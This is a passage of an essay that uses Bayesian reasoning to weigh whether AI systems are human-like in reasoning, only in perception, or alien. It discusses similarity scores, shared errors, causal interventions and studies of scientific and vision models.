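P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / P(*E*)

where P(*E*) is the sum of P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) over all the hypotheses. Evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely. Consider three hypotheses about AI systems:

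- They are human-like throughout, including in their reasoning and goals.
- They are human-like only in perception and broad categories.
- They are alien throughout.

Suppose each explanation starts with a probability of one third, and high similarity scores have a likelihood of 0.9 under the first, 0.85 under the second and 0.1 under the third. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The first two likelihoods are close because scores such as CKA depend mostly on a few large directions of variation, which systems can share even if they agree only on broad categories. Multiplying each likelihood by one third and dividing by the total gives updated probabilities of about 0.49, 0.46 and 0.05.

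The evidence nearly excludes the third hypothesis but hardly separates the first two. Someone who started out thinking the second hypothesis six times as likely as the first would still think it 5.7 times as likely. Other numbers give different results:

| Imagined evidence | Probability under each hypothesis (throughout / perception only / alien) | Probability of each hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
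| High similarity | 0.9 / 0.85 / 0.1 | 0.49 / 0.46 / 0.05 |
| High similarity that alien systems often show too | 0.9 / 0.85 / 0.5 | 0.40 / 0.38 / 0.22 |
| Low similarity | 0.1 / 0.15 / 0.9 | 0.09 / 0.13 / 0.78 |
| A match that perception alone seldom produces | 0.9 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.69 / 0.23 / 0.08 |
| A match that perception alone almost never produces | 0.9 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 |

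The second row shows that high similarity is weaker evidence against alienness if a rival explanation (shared data, a shared design or familiar test items) can make alien systems look alike. Errors in the scores, such as the inflation that Gröger and colleagues corrected, also weaken this evidence. The third row shows that the measurements were still worth making, because low similarity would have been strong evidence for alienness.

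More studies of the same kind would add little. Each would multiply the odds of the first hypothesis over the second by only 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06. If the two start out equally likely, it would take 52 independent studies to make the first 19 times as likely as the second. One result like that in the last row would shift the odds almost as much. Real studies are also far from independent, because they often use the same models and photographs.

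### Evidence that could separate the first two hypotheses

Matching errors are more informative than matching correct answers. Different systems can agree on a correct answer because it fits the facts, but the facts seldom lead them to the same wrong answer. Suppose two systems each answer 90 per cent of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will still agree on about 82 per cent of the questions but share only about ten errors. If they share 60, they probably have something else in common.

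The kind of error also matters. If a network and a person both mistake a husky for a wolf, that fits both hypotheses, since both say that AI perceives much as people do. Shared mistakes in reasoning would favour the first hypothesis, unless the system had learned them from human text. A language model may repeat a common misconception because it appeared often in the training text.

Similarity scores are a poor substitute for comparing errors. Usama and Chang found that CKA, a similarity score, averaged 0.951 between models that gave different answers to a question and 0.906 between models that gave the same answer.

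Testing concepts under strong optimisation could separate the hypotheses well, because a concept that matches ours only in ordinary cases will probably fail the test. Adversarial examples show that many image classifiers fail this way even for apples, which counts against calling those classifiers human-like throughout. But researchers can calculate the input that most strongly activates a network, and they have no comparable method for a whole human brain. People might fail too if researchers could search their concepts as thoroughly.

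*Causal intervention* shows whether a system uses the features it shares with others. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one language model's activity whether that model would answer a question correctly. When they applied it to other models, the classifier was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Their intervention, removing the activity that best predicted correctness, changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers, depending on the method.

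They conclude that the models share this information without using it. That may be true, but it is weak evidence against shared reasoning. A student's frown may predict a wrong answer, but hiding the frown wouldn't change the answer. A more useful test would be to change an intermediate step, such as the sum in a calculation about months, and check whether the same change has the same effect in another system. A match would strongly favour the first hypothesis, because systems that shared only perception would be unlikely to use the same intermediate steps. Comparisons with people are harder, since researchers can rarely change one step of a person's reasoning so precisely.

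*Teaching a concept across systems* tests whether a learner can extend the concept to new cases, as the grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's. Success shows that a concept can be translated, but the two minds may still have been very different beforehand. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of the honeybee's dance, which bees use to show each other where to find food. People came to understand it after years of study, and nobody concludes from this that bees think like us. The speed of learning is therefore more informative than success alone. The first hypothesis would gain some support if people needed no more examples to learn a machine's concept than to learn one from another person.

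Training models on data with little human influence would help show whether the world itself produces human-like minds. Many chemistry models come close to this because they learn from the positions of atoms and the forces between them. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of which represent molecules, materials or proteins. The better a materials model predicted energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. The representations of models that read molecules as strings of text also partly matched those of models that used the positions of atoms in space.

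This is good evidence that convergence doesn't require human photographs or prose. But on familiar materials, sharing training data made models more alike than sharing a design did. On unfamiliar molecules, the models grouped by design instead. Nearly all of them performed poorly on these molecules and represented almost the same incomplete information, so high similarity can also be a sign of shared failure. The energies they learned to predict came from a standard approximation to quantum mechanics, so the models may have partly converged on a human theory. The study also didn't compare the models with human minds.

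Raugel and colleagues compared copies of DINOv3 trained on ordinary photographs, satellite images and microscope images of cells. The satellite and cell models partly matched early visual areas, which suggests that simple patterns common to many kinds of image are enough to start a brain-like representation.

The model trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best, but the comparison favoured it because the people in the scanner were also looking at ordinary photographs. A fairer experiment would also record their brains while they looked at satellite and microscope images. Even that would provide little evidence about the first hypothesis, since a network trained only on images of cells has had no chance to learn human reasoning or goals. AlphaZero provides a better test because it had to choose moves and plan ahead. It developed many human chess concepts without seeing a human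 game, but its only goal, winning, was given to it by its designers.
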